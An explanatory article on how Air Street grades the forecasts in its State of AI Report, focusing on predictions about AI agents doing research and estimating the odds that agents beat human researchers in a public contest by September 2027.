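Air Street grades its own forecasts as hits, partials or misses, with a one-line reason for each, and says it never edits the original wording. State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts graded since 2018. Last year's ten produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Three earlier forecasts were about AI doing research or improving itself:

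| Year made | Forecast | Grade | Air Street's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the best existing results in a complex environment, such as science | Miss | The work was promising, but no such result had appeared |
| 2024 | A major conference or workshop accepts a paper by an AI Scientist | Hit | A workshop accepted one |
| 2025 | Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Three projects reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement that they were significant |

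The 2024 prediction counted as a hit only because its wording included "or workshop". According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the team behind the paper withdrew it after the review, as agreed beforehand. Air Street was also generous in scoring a forecast that a Chinese laboratory would lead a major leaderboard. It recorded a hit when Kimi K3 came first on one web development ranking, while noting that this was not overall supremacy. The literal wording of both forecasts allowed an easy hit, but the new forecast prevents this by stating the conditions that would make a win hard.

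The blog post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called Air Street's grading of the previous round "tough but fair". Its author gave the discovery forecast a 35% chance, then moved to 50% after traders on a prediction market put it at 60%. The traders had already asked what "meaningful" meant and how much human help the rules allowed. Air Street later cited the first of these issues as its reason for awarding only partial credit.

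Under Air Street's rules, a forecast gets a partial if it was right about the direction but missed a specific condition. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) also wanted each part of a forecast to be graded, not just its theme. So if an AI team beat AI-assisted researchers at a task that people had chosen, the prediction would probably get a partial. It might also get one if the AI team beat researchers working without AI, or if a company claimed to have run such a contest privately. Air Street advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

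A full hit requires agents that are good enough to win and a public contest that shows it. Suppose there is a 35% chance that agents could win on the strict terms by September 2027. That is below most forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because the deadline comes sooner and the opponents have AI too. Suppose also that, if agents could win, there is a 30% chance that somebody holds a convincing contest and publishes the result in time. The chance of a full hit is then 0.35 × 0.30, or about 10%. If people may choose the question, the two guesses might rise to 70% and 60%, which would raise the chance of a win to about 42%.

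The inputs are guesses, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion next year would set the first one much higher. But even at 90%, the chance of a strict hit would be only 27% unless an organiser also became more likely to come forward. AI companies could change that most easily, because they have the chips, the researchers and the strongest agents.
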